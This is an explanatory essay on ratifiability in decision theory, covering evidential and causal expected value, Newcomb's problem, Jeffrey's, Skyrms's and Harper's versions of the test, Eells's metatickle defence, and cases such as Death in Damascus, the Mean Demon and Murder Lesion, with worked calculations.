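# Ratifiable decisions and programs that endorse their own execution

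## How can a choice be evidence about the situation it is made in?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its possible acts, given how probable it takes various facts to be and how much it wants various results. Most of it treats a choice as something that changes the world, but a choice can also carry information. An observer can learn something about a person from what they decide. The person deciding can also learn something about other people from the decision, if those people have already predicted it or are likely to reason their way to the same one. An agent can use this information to check a decision before acting. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. One can test a program that makes decisions in the same way, by asking whether its acts are the best ones by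 its own standard, given that it is the program running.

### Acts, states and expected value

An example from the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* introduces the basic vocabulary. Someone is about to go out and can take an umbrella or leave it at home. These two options are her acts, the things she can make true at will. Rain and dry weather are the states, which are ways the world may be that matter to the outcome and that her act does not causally influence. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much she values that outcome.

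| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.3. To find the expected value of an act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state and adds the products. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of (0 × 0.3) + (−1 × 0.7) = −0.7, and leaving it has an expected value of (−10 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = −3. She should take it even though she thinks a dry day is more likely, because getting soaked is so much worse than carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. The two acts would have equal expected values if the probability of rain were 1/11. An expected value is a weighted average, not a forecast, and no outcome in the table has a utility of −0.7.

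If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, it *dominates* the other, and the agent can prefer it without working out which state is likelier, provided the states are independent of the acts. A student might ignore this condition and argue that studying for her exam is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she values passing without study at 5 and passing with study at 1, failing without study at −2 and failing with study at −8. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not, so studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has an expected value of −0.6. Passing the exam is not a state in the sense above, since studying helps to bring it about.

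### Signs without causes

One event can make another more probable without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second toss becomes more probable, because the coin may well favour heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. For this reason, the main dispute in this part of decision theory is whether an agent should always weight outcomes by how probable they are *given* the act.

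Acts can be signs in the same way. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, includes an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a dominant gene for a fatal disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency to be scholarly. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. He reasons that becoming an academic would show that he probably has the gene, so he picks baseball. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice changes what he should believe about who his father is, which was settled decades earlier.

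Two formulas mark the difference. Write u(A, S) for the utility of doing act A in state S, P(S) for the probability of S, and P(S | A) for the probability of S conditional on A, that is, P(S and A) divided by P(A). Then, adding over all the states:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + …

V, the Jeffrey value of an act A, measures how good the news would be if the agent learned that she was going to do A. U, the act's causal expected utility, measures how well she can expect A to serve her ends, given what she now believes about the things she cannot influence. In the umbrella example, V and U are equal because taking an umbrella is no evidence about the weather.

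The U formula has the form that the statistician L. J. Savage gave expected utility in 1954, which requires acts and states to be independent. In 1965 Jeffrey replaced the plain probabilities with conditional ones, so that an agent could also consider states that depend on what she does, such as passing an exam. Causal theorists moved back towards Savage's approach in the 1970s and 1980s. Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if the agent did A, S would be the case", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea. David Lewis kept plain probabilities and required each state to specify how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold. They all yield U for states that the act does not influence.

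V and U rank the options differently in a false story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which smoking does not cause cancer and a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a toy version in which smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. Someone who believes the story might put the probability of cancer at 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Then V(smoke) = (−9 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.2) = −7 and V(abstain) = −10 × 0.2 = −2, so abstaining has the higher V. But in the story, abstaining does not prevent cancer. Whatever probability p she currently gives to cancer, U(smoke) is 1 − 10p and U(abstain) is −10p, so smoking has the higher U by exactly 1.

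### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for arguing about V and U, and Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows all this and cares only about the money.

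| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let each dollar be worth one unit of utility, and let the agent be 99% confident that the prediction is right, whichever act she chooses. The Jeffrey values are then:

V(one box) = (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

V(two boxes) = (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

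The predictor can be far less accurate than this. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner worked out that taking one box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The table can also be read down its columns. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 rather than 1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both pays 1,000 rather than 0. Taking both is better by 1,000 in each state, so U(two boxes) exceeds U(one box) by 1,000 whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there. Neither act dominates if the states are redescribed as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", but these are not states in the sense that U requires, because once the prediction has been made, the agent's choice settles whether it is right.

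Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should choose an act with the highest V, and most of them therefore take one box. The goal is money, and people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. An agent who accepts this record, and has no reason to think herself an exception, can expect the same results. The evidential view also avoids relying on causation, which lacks the exact definition that conditional probability has. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a more formal argument. On Jeffrey's account of desire, V(A) is how desirable the agent finds it that she does A. Anyone who rejects V as the guide to choice therefore has to say that rational people sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than another available one, which sounds odd.

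Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should choose an act with the highest U, and so take both boxes. By the time she chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and her choice cannot change that. A friend who had seen inside the box and wanted her to have as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, so she knows what the better-informed advice is without hearing it. Causal theorists attribute the one-boxers' greater wealth to the options they were given. One-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, whereas most two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. The predictor rewarded one-boxers for being the kind of people who take one box, but causal theorists deny that this makes the act sensible. They can even agree that someone who hears of the problem before the prediction should cultivate a disposition to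 take one box, while maintaining that the act itself is a mistake.

Neither camp has persuaded the other. Of the first 148 letters that reached Gardner, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking two. Professional philosophers lean the other way. *Decision Theory* cites a November 2009 survey in which 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21.3% towards one, while the rest were undecided or gave another answer. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions do not settle the issue.

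Some evidential theorists deny that the choice is as informative as it looks. In the smoking story, the gene works by producing a desire to smoke. A woman who feels the desire already has the evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking gives her no further evidence, so smoking has the higher V after all. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt "tickle" of desire. Ellery Eells extended it to Newcomb's problem, where an agent who knows the beliefs and desires behind both her choice and the prediction could treat the choice as no extra evidence, and so take both boxes on evidential grounds. But people do not always know their own motives, and a predictor might know more about how an agent decides than she does. Isaac Levi raised a different objection, that someone who is still deliberating cannot have probabilities for her own acts, in which case P(S | A) has no proper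 basis. James Joyce answered that a deliberating agent may legitimately have such probabilities, and that causal decision theory can in any case do without them.

### Games, policies and programs

A choice can be evidence even without a predictor, if someone else thinks like the person choosing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners in separate rooms each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will do whatever she does. Counting each year as −1, V(silent) is −2.4 and V(confess) is −4. But confessing has the higher U, because it spares her three years if her partner confesses and one year if her partner stays silent. The partner's act is a state here, as the prediction was in Newcomb's problem.

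In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to confess. If one switched to silence while the other still confessed, she would serve eight years instead of five. Both would do better if they both stayed silent, but confessing is still an equilibrium because the definition considers only one player's change at a time.

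Some games have no equilibrium if each player must choose a definite act. One example is matching pennies, in which Ann and Bob each show heads or tails on a coin. Ann wins a unit from Bob if the coins match and loses a unit to him if they differ. The table lists Ann's gain first, then Bob's.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Ann: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

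In every cell somebody has lost and would have won by showing the other side. The players can avoid this with a mixed act, which leaves the choice among simpler acts to a chance device with fixed probabilities. If Bob shows heads with probability q, Ann's expected gain is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, she does best to show heads every time, and then Bob would rather show tails. If q is below one half, she does best to show tails every time, and then Bob would rather show heads. She is indifferent only at q = 1/2, and the same calculation fixes her own probability at one half. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for each player to toss a fair coin. Each then expects to gain 0, and neither can improve on that alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one equilibrium once players may randomise. The players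 here toss their coins independently, whereas in the wider notion of correlated equilibrium they may respond to linked signals. Whether mixing helps an agent depends on the problem, though. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.

An agent that has to decide on many occasions needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an act, or probabilities of acts, for each piece of information the agent may have. "Take the umbrella if the forecast puts the chance of rain above one in eleven" is a policy, and so is "toss a fair coin whatever you hear". A program is a procedure that computes a policy, and it may use time, memory or random bits. Different programs can compute the same policy. One might calculate the expected values every morning while another looks up the forecast in a stored table, and someone who saw only which days the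 agent took the umbrella could not tell which program was running.

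## What is a ratifiable decision?

Richard Jeffrey devised ratifiability as a test for single acts, to repair his earlier decision theory. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he held that an agent should choose an act with the highest V. This rule doesn't refer to causes, and according to James Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey counted that among its main virtues. Newcomb's problem then convinced him that the rule can go wrong, because he thought the agent should take both boxes even though taking one has the higher V. Causal theorists concluded that decision theory has to include causes. Jeffrey looked for a way to reach their answer without doing so, first in a 1981 article and then in the second edition of his book in 1983.

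Jeffrey proposed that an agent evaluate each act using the probabilities she would have after finally deciding on it. The decision is ratifiable if, by those probabilities, no alternative has a higher expected value. His slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." An agent who follows this advice discards the unratifiable acts and then picks the best of those that remain. Joyce (2009) explains the idea's appeal by saying that an agent who chooses an unratifiable act puts herself in a position from which it seems foolish to go through with it.

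### Deciding and doing

Jeffrey's test starts from the supposition that the agent has decided on an act, not that she has performed it. To test one-boxing, she has to compare V for one box with V for two boxes on the same supposition. If she supposed that she actually takes one box, then taking two would have a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on taking two would require her to divide by zero. If she supposes only that she has decided on one box, some small chance remains that she will take two. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes the test precise along these lines:

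V(B | decided on A) = P(S₁ | B and decided on A) × u(B, S₁) + P(S₂ | B and decided on A) × u(B, S₂) + …

Act A is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense if V(A | decided on A) is at least as great as V(B | decided on A) for every alternative B.

It must be possible for the agent to decide on one act but perform another. In Jeffrey's examples, death or a cerebral haemorrhage might stop a prisoner from confessing after she has decided to, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal might make her confess after she has decided not to. A change of mind does not count, because the supposition concerns her final decision.

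The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect of separating a decision from its performance. Suppose the prison sentences are the same as before and the prisoner is nearly certain that her partner will decide as she does. Jeffrey also assumed that, given her decision, her performance provides no further evidence about his. If she has decided to confess, her partner will almost certainly confess too, so confessing has a value of about −5 and silence about −8. If she has decided to stay silent, he almost certainly will too, so confessing has a value of about 0 and silence about −1. Confessing is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable act.

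The test has to keep the correlations that matter, as in the case of the student who argued that studying was pointless. If she decides to study and then spends the week in hospital, she will probably fail, because her chance of passing depends on studying, not on deciding to study. Whichever decision we suppose she has made, studying has a value of about 0.1 and not studying has a value of about −0.6, so only studying is ratifiable. Jeffrey had in effect found a substitute for causation. If an act influences a state, the correlation between them should remain when we suppose that the agent has decided. If the act is merely a symptom of the state, the correlation should disappear, because the decision already provides all the evidence that the act would. Philosophers then say that the decision *screens off* the act from the state.

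### Correlations that survive the decision

Bas van Fraassen found a case in which a merely symptomatic correlation does not disappear. Suppose the prisoner's partner is her clone, and whatever might stop her from confessing after she had decided to confess would probably stop him as well. If she has decided to confess and does so, he has probably confessed too, so confessing is worth about −5. But if something stops her, it has probably stopped him too, so silence is worth about −1. Confessing is therefore no longer ratifiable. Silence is ratifiable, because if she has decided on silence, it is still worth about −1 and confessing about −5. Jeffrey was still sure that she should confess, because her act has no influence on her partner's.

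Sobel accepts that the case is possible but doubts that it is plausible. A haemorrhage does not usually strike two prisoners together, and influences that work by changing their minds are excluded. He offers a case that needs no such coincidence. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has run out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, when and only when there is popcorn to buy. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will almost certainly go to the lobby if and only if the signal moves him to.

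| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the lobby | very good | very bad |
| Stay | bad | so-so |

Suppose he has decided to go. He is then nearly sure that there is popcorn, and an accident that kept him in his seat would be no evidence against it, so going is ratifiable. Now suppose he has decided to stay. If he found himself walking to the lobby anyway, that would be good evidence that the signal was working on him and that there was popcorn. Going therefore looks much better than staying even on the supposition that he has decided to stay, so staying is not ratifiable. Jeffrey's test selects going, although he is nearly certain that there is nothing to buy, whereas U favours staying.

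In Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma one act dominates, so an agent who breaks the correlation by any means gets the causal theorist's answer. In the popcorn problem neither act dominates, and Sobel thinks philosophers would never have tried repairs like Jeffrey's if they had considered more cases of this kind. Jeffrey conceded part of the point in his second edition, where he wrote that the test gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases but "(alas!) not all". Sobel noticed that this remark looks like a last-minute insertion. In *Decision*, a later chapter, Jeffrey wrote that his criterion "proved to break down in certain cases".

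### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, keeps Jeffrey's idea but adds the distinction between acts and the states that they do not influence. In this setting U(B|A) is the value of act B, with the probabilities of the states taken conditional on act A:

U(B|A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(B, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(B, S₂) + …

Act A is ratifiable if U(A|A) is at least as great as U(B|A) for every alternative B.

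In this version, the agent supposes that she does A, updates her probabilities for the states on that supposition, and then works out what each act would yield in those states. She never has to condition on doing B while supposing that she does A, so this version doesn't need a gap between deciding and doing.

Replacing B with A in the formula gives P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …, which is the definition of V(A). So V(A) = U(A|A). An act A is therefore ratifiable if V(A) is at least as great as U(B|A) for every rival B, whatever the value of V(B).

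In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor whom the agent takes to be 99% reliable, the million has a probability of 0.99 on the supposition that she takes one box. Then:

U(one box | one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

U(two boxes | one box) = (0.99 × 1,001,000) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 991,000

On the supposition that she takes both boxes, the million has a probability of 0.01:

U(two boxes | two boxes) = (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

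U(one box | two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Taking one box fails the test and taking two passes it, each by 1,000. The margin doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because the second box adds 1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. An evidential theorist compares 990,000 with 11,000, but these figures rest on different suppositions about what is in the opaque box. An agent applying the ratifiability test compares the acts under one supposition at a time.

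Skyrms's definition also handles the cases where Jeffrey's failed. With the clone, only confessing is ratifiable, because the agent holds her partner's act fixed when she considers the alternative, even if an accident might affect them both. In the popcorn problem, staying is the sensible act, and it is now ratifiable because, on the supposition that the man stays, there is almost certainly no popcorn and going would be very bad. Going is also ratifiable, so the test alone does not settle what he should do.

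This method requires the causal judgement that Jeffrey wanted to avoid. If the student wrongly treats passing and failing as states, the formula uses the same 90% chance of passing to evaluate both acts on the supposition that she studies. U(study | study) is 0.1, but U(not study | study) is (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × −2) = 4.3. Studying would therefore be unratifiable, while not studying would be ratifiable, and the formula would reproduce the lazy student's fallacy. She can recognise that she has chosen the wrong states only if she knows that studying affects the result.

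Skyrms points out that even Jeffrey's original theory requires some causal judgement, since the agent has to identify which propositions she can make true at will. Once she has also identified the states, she can choose the act with the highest U and does not need ratifiability to correct V. Skyrms therefore thinks that ratifiability matters mainly because it raises questions about how people deliberate, about equilibrium in games, and about what an agent who knows her own rationality should expect herself to do.

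### Other versions of the test

Harper (1986) had reached an equivalent definition by another route in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*. He starts from games in which one player's act has no influence on the other's. Instead of states, he uses hypotheses about the objective chance of each act the other player could take. An act can change how probable the agent finds these hypotheses, but not the chances themselves.

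One of his examples separates the two kinds of supposition that the test combines. The agent chooses between A1 and A2 while another player chooses between B1 and B2. She is certain that he will play B1 if she plays A1, and B2 if she plays A2. Her payoffs are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 2 |

V(A1) is 3 and V(A2) is 2, so an evidential theorist recommends A1. To test A1, the agent first supposes that she plays it and, taking this as evidence about the other player, concludes that he plays B1. She then holds B1 fixed, on the assumption that her act cannot affect his, and finds that A2 would yield 10. This is more than A1 would yield, so A1 is not ratifiable. If she let his act vary with hers in the second step, she would be comparing 3 with 2 again.

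Harper gives ratifiability more weight than Skyrms does. He recommends that an agent choose the ratifiable act with the highest U, even if an unratifiable act has a higher U. His reason is that committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

*Ratifiability and stability* (Rabinowicz 1988) opposes this use of the idea. "Stability" is Rabinowicz's word for a close relative of Jeffrey's notion, and Skyrms equates it with the definition he shares with Harper. In 1985 Rabinowicz thought that stability should carry some weight in a decision, but by 1988 he held that it gives an agent no reason for or against an option. The disagreement is about whether the test should guide a decision, not how it is defined, and it makes a practical difference only when the act with the highest U is unratifiable.

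*A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (Shin, 1991) formalises Jeffrey's version and then derives the same structure from an agent's beliefs about what would be true if she acted differently. Under certain restrictions on those beliefs, the evidential and causal theories coincide. Shin's derivation does not need Jeffrey's gap between decision and act, but the beliefs it uses are close to the causal beliefs that Jeffrey hoped to leave out. Of these versions, only Jeffrey's original relies on conditional probability alone once the acts and decisions are listed, and it is also the one that fails in the clone and popcorn cases.

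### Where a ratifiable choice leads

An agent's beliefs can change while she deliberates, so an act that looks ratifiable at the start might not be the best act by the time she chooses. Skyrms models deliberation as a period in which the agent's probabilities for her own acts shift until one of them reaches 1. The probabilities of the states conditional on the acts may also change, but only continuously. His first theorem is that if the act she settles on stays ratifiable throughout some final stretch of deliberation, it has the highest U at the moment of choice.

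To prove it, he supposes the opposite, that she settles on A but some other act B has a higher U at that moment. By then A has a probability of 1, so supposing that she does A adds nothing to what she believes, and U(B|A) must also exceed U(A|A). Both quantities have changed continuously, so U(B|A) must already have exceeded U(A|A) for at least a short time before the end. A was therefore not ratifiable during that time, which contradicts the assumption.

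The theorem concerns U as the agent calculates it with her final beliefs. In the popcorn problem, suppose the man persuades himself to go and takes his decision as evidence of the signal. By the time he stands up, he is almost sure that there is popcorn, so going has the highest U given his final beliefs. He satisfies the theorem even though he began almost certain that there was no popcorn.

Jeffrey and others had hoped for a more ambitious result, that V and U would agree by the end of deliberation, so that an evidential theorist who thought for long enough would choose like a causal one. V and U do agree for the chosen act A, because once A has a probability of 1, the probabilities of the states given A equal their unconditional probabilities. The rejected acts then have a probability of 0, so their V is undefined. Skyrms therefore compares U at the moment of choice with the values V approaches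 as that moment nears.

His second theorem is that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation makes V and U agree in this limit from every coherent starting point. An agent's beliefs are coherent if no set of bets, each of which she finds fair or favourable, would together guarantee her a loss. His proof needs only one case, which he calls the Nice Demon. In it, a demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged the state so that she will receive a reward if the prediction is right.

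| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent is certain that the demon is right, so she gives the two mismatches between act and state a probability of zero. She begins with a probability of 0.9 that she will choose act 1 in state 1 and 0.1 that she will choose act 2 in state 2. At this point, V(act 1) is 1 and V(act 2) is 2, whereas U(act 1) is 0.9 and U(act 2) is 0.2.

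Coherence prevents her from raising those zeros as she deliberates. If she did, someone could get from her for free a bet that pays $1 if act and state don't match, because she initially thinks the bet is worthless. Once she gave a mismatch some positive probability, that person could sell the bet back to her at the price she then considered fair, and she would be certain to lose money. So she remains certain that act and state match, and V stays at 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2 all the way to the limit. If she ends by choosing act 1, she is sure of state 1, and U is 1 for act 1 and 0 for act 2. If she ends by choosing act 2, U is 0 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. In both cases, U differs from V for the act she doesn't choose.

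Choosing act 1 is more damaging to the evidential theorist than choosing act 2, because V and U then rank the acts differently. If she chooses act 2, V and U differ in their values for the rejected act but both rank act 2 first. An agent who starts at 0.9 against 0.2 and always leans towards the act with the higher U would end in the conflict. Skyrms allows that a defender of agreement might deny that a rational agent could start with beliefs like these. He adds that, for an agent who already knows she will maximise U, the troublesome cases are ones like the Nice Demon rather than Newcomb's problem. In the Nice Demon neither act dominates and both are ratifiable, whereas in Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

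### The metatickle defence

The hope that V and U might converge came largely from Ellery Eells, who considerably influenced Jeffrey's proposal. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells argued that an agent who maximises V will do what the causal theory recommends. His argument extends the tickle defence from felt desires to "metatickles", his term for facts about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that any common cause of the prediction and the choice can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she accepts this and knows what she believes and wants, she already has all the evidence about the prediction that her choice could provide. The states are then independent of her acts, V equals U, and she takes both boxes.

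Jeffrey's 1981 version relied on the agent's beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation, since those are the ones she acts on. Sobel suggests that ratifiability may have appealed to Jeffrey as a way to extend the same benefit to less sophisticated people. Jeffrey's agent only has to suppose that she has made a decision, while Eells's has to know her own beliefs and desires.

In the 1980s Skyrms tested Eells's reasoning by modelling the deliberation step by step. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) sets out the model. At each step the agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher V. Let d be the probability of the million given that she takes one box, minus its probability given that she takes two. With Newcomb's payoffs, taking one box has the higher V as long as d is above 0.001. Skyrms took Eells's idea to mean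 that d shrinks continuously to zero as the agent approaches certainty that she will choose one act or the other.

An undecided agent starts with a large d, so she leans towards taking one box. As she grows more certain that she will, d falls. Shortly before she reaches certainty, d is 0.001 and V is the same for both acts, so she stops growing more certain. If she became any more certain, two-boxing would look better and she would drift back. She ends up almost sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who was nearly certain of two-boxing from the start would go on to take both boxes. A causal theorist forbids one-boxing altogether, so the two theories still disagree.

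Eells replied that an agent also feels some urgency to act, which would carry her past the point of indecision. Huttegger objects that urgency is not among the beliefs and desires that the evidential theory uses, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory.

Huttegger instead changes the assumption about what makes the correlation fade. In Skyrms's model, it fades only as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. Huttegger lets it fade as she learns about her own attitudes, whatever she is inclined to do, and assumes that once gone it does not return. The agent may still lean towards one box at first and reach a point where V is the same for both acts. But she has no reason to stop there, because d is still positive and she can still learn something by thinking further. As d falls below 0.001, V becomes higher for taking both boxes and stays higher. Except from some special starting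 points at the edges of the model, she always ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

This result depends largely on the assumption that the correlation will fade. Huttegger shows that an evidential deliberator need not get stuck along the way, but he does not claim that all deliberators lose the correlation. Deliberation can repeat itself without producing information, and the predictor may know something about how the agent chooses that she cannot discover by reflection. He says that in such a case she does not see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a rule that she endorses. David Lewis had raised a similar objection to Eells, arguing that a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational or do not fully know themselves. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of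 the two theories, and that any theory is hard to follow for someone who cannot supply what it requires.

Huttegger's conclusion is compatible with Skyrms's second theorem, because his argument concerns Newcomb's problem and its main result covers agents who begin with some doubt about the correlation. In the Nice Demon the agent begins with no doubt, and coherence prevents her from acquiring any. Sobel's objection is also unaffected. If the man in the cinema follows V from the start, he leans towards going, takes this as a sign of popcorn, and leans further. The correlation may vanish by the end, and V and U may then give the same answer, but that answer will be to go to the lobby. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether his inclination was good evidence about the popcorn. Sobel holds that staying was the only sensible course, given how sure the man was at the beginning.

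Jeffrey gave up the search for a rule that would solve these problems and came to doubt that they are decision problems at all. In *Decision*, he argues that a person who regards an act as a cause keeps the probability of the result given the act constant while she makes up her mind. The smoker who believes in a gene for both smoking and cancer cannot do this. Suppose she gives herself a 30% chance of having the bad form of the gene. People with the bad form have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, and for the others the figures are 50% and 1%. At first, her probability of cancer is 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. If she became certain that she had the bad form, both figures would become 20%, and if she became certain that she did not, both would become 1%. The probability of cancer given the form of the gene stays constant. Jeffrey concluded that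 she is finding out which odds of smoking her genes have already given her, more than choosing between smoking and quitting. In *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, Joyce (2007) rejects the requirement that the probabilities of results given acts stay constant, and with it Jeffrey's reason for setting Newcomb's problem aside.

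## What should an agent do when no option is ratifiable, or when several are?

Newcomb's problem has only one ratifiable act. Other problems have none, several, or only one, which most people would not want to choose. Philosophers disagree about these cases, and their disagreement bears on whether ratifiability should guide choice at all.

### Death in Damascus and the Mean Demon

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known problem without a ratifiable act, Death in Damascus, in 1978. A man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death, a very reliable predictor, has already predicted which city the man will choose and will look for him there. The man cannot influence where Death looks. Harper later put the problem in a table, with −100 for meeting Death and 0 for escaping him.

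| | Death looks in Damascus | Death looks in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Suppose the man is 99% confident that the prediction is right. If he supposes he stays, U(stay | stay) is −99 and U(go | stay) is −1. If he supposes he goes, U(go | go) is −99 and U(stay | go) is −1. Neither act is ratifiable, because deciding on either city gives him a reason to prefer the other. An evidential theorist sees no paradox here, because V is −99 for both acts. On this view, the man is merely unlucky and may do either.

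In Skyrms's Mean Demon, a demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged the state so that she suffers if the prediction is right. She is certain that the prediction is right, and the penalty is worse for one act than for the other.

| | State 1 (demon foresaw act 1) | State 2 (demon foresaw act 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

Neither act is ratifiable. U(act 1 | act 1) is −50, but U(act 2 | act 1) is 0. Similarly, U(act 2 | act 2) is −100, but U(act 1 | act 2) is 0.

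The Mean Demon also limits what the agent can know about herself. If she is sure that she will maximise U and that she will choose act 1, she is also sure of state 1, where act 2 is better, so her beliefs contradict each other. The same happens if she is sure of act 2. Skyrms found only one way for her to be sure that she will maximise U, which is to assign a probability of 2/3 to choosing act 1 and 1/3 to choosing act 2. U is then about −33.3 for both acts, so she will maximise it whichever she chooses.

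### Murder Lesion

This problem can arise without a predictor. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) discusses a case that Andy Egan published in 2007. The agent has a gun aimed at King Alfred. If she shoots and kills him, his brother will take the throne and begin a golden age, which she values at 10. If she shoots and misses, Alfred will have her tortured, which she values at −10. If she refrains, nothing changes, which she values at 0.

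Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss when they shoot. The lesion also leads 70% of them to shoot. Only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, and they never miss. In the agent's population, 30% of people have the lesion, so the probability that she has it and shoots is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability that she lacks it and shoots is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Her probability of having the lesion is therefore 0.21/0.28 = 0.75 if she shoots and (0.3 × 0.3)/(1 − 0.28) = 0.125 if she refrains.

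If p is the probability of the lesion, shooting is worth −10p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 20p. This gives:

U(shoot) = 10 − (20 × 0.3) = 4

U(shoot | shoot) = 10 − (20 × 0.75) = −5

U(shoot | refrain) = 10 − (20 × 0.125) = 7.5

Refraining is worth 0 whichever act we suppose she chooses. Shooting is worth less than that if we suppose she shoots and more if we suppose she refrains, so neither act is ratifiable.

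Egan concluded from such cases that causal decision theory is wrong. As Joyce reports the argument, causal decision theory requires the agent to shoot, because 4 is more than 0, but refraining is the only rational choice. An agent who shoots does so because she believes she probably lacks the lesion, and shooting is good evidence against that belief. Joyce denies both that causal decision theory requires shooting and that refraining is the only rational choice.

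### Mixed acts

One response is to give the agent more options. Suppose the agent facing the Mean Demon can set a chance device to produce act 1 with probability p and act 2 with probability 1 − p. The demon can foresee the setting but not the outcome, and he chooses between the states with the same probabilities. Then:

U(act 1 | mixture) = −50p

U(act 2 | mixture) = −100(1 − p)

The two acts have the same expected value, about −33.3, when p is 2/3. The mixture's value is a weighted average of theirs, so it is also −33.3. No alternative is better, so the mixture is ratifiable. No other value of p is ratifiable, because act 2 would be better than the mixture if p were higher, and act 1 would be better if p were lower. The 2/3 mixture also protects her if she is wrong about how the demon responds, because its expected value is −33.3 in both states. In state 1 she has a 2/3 chance of choosing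 act 1 and losing 50, and in state 2 she has a 1/3 chance of choosing act 2 and losing 100.

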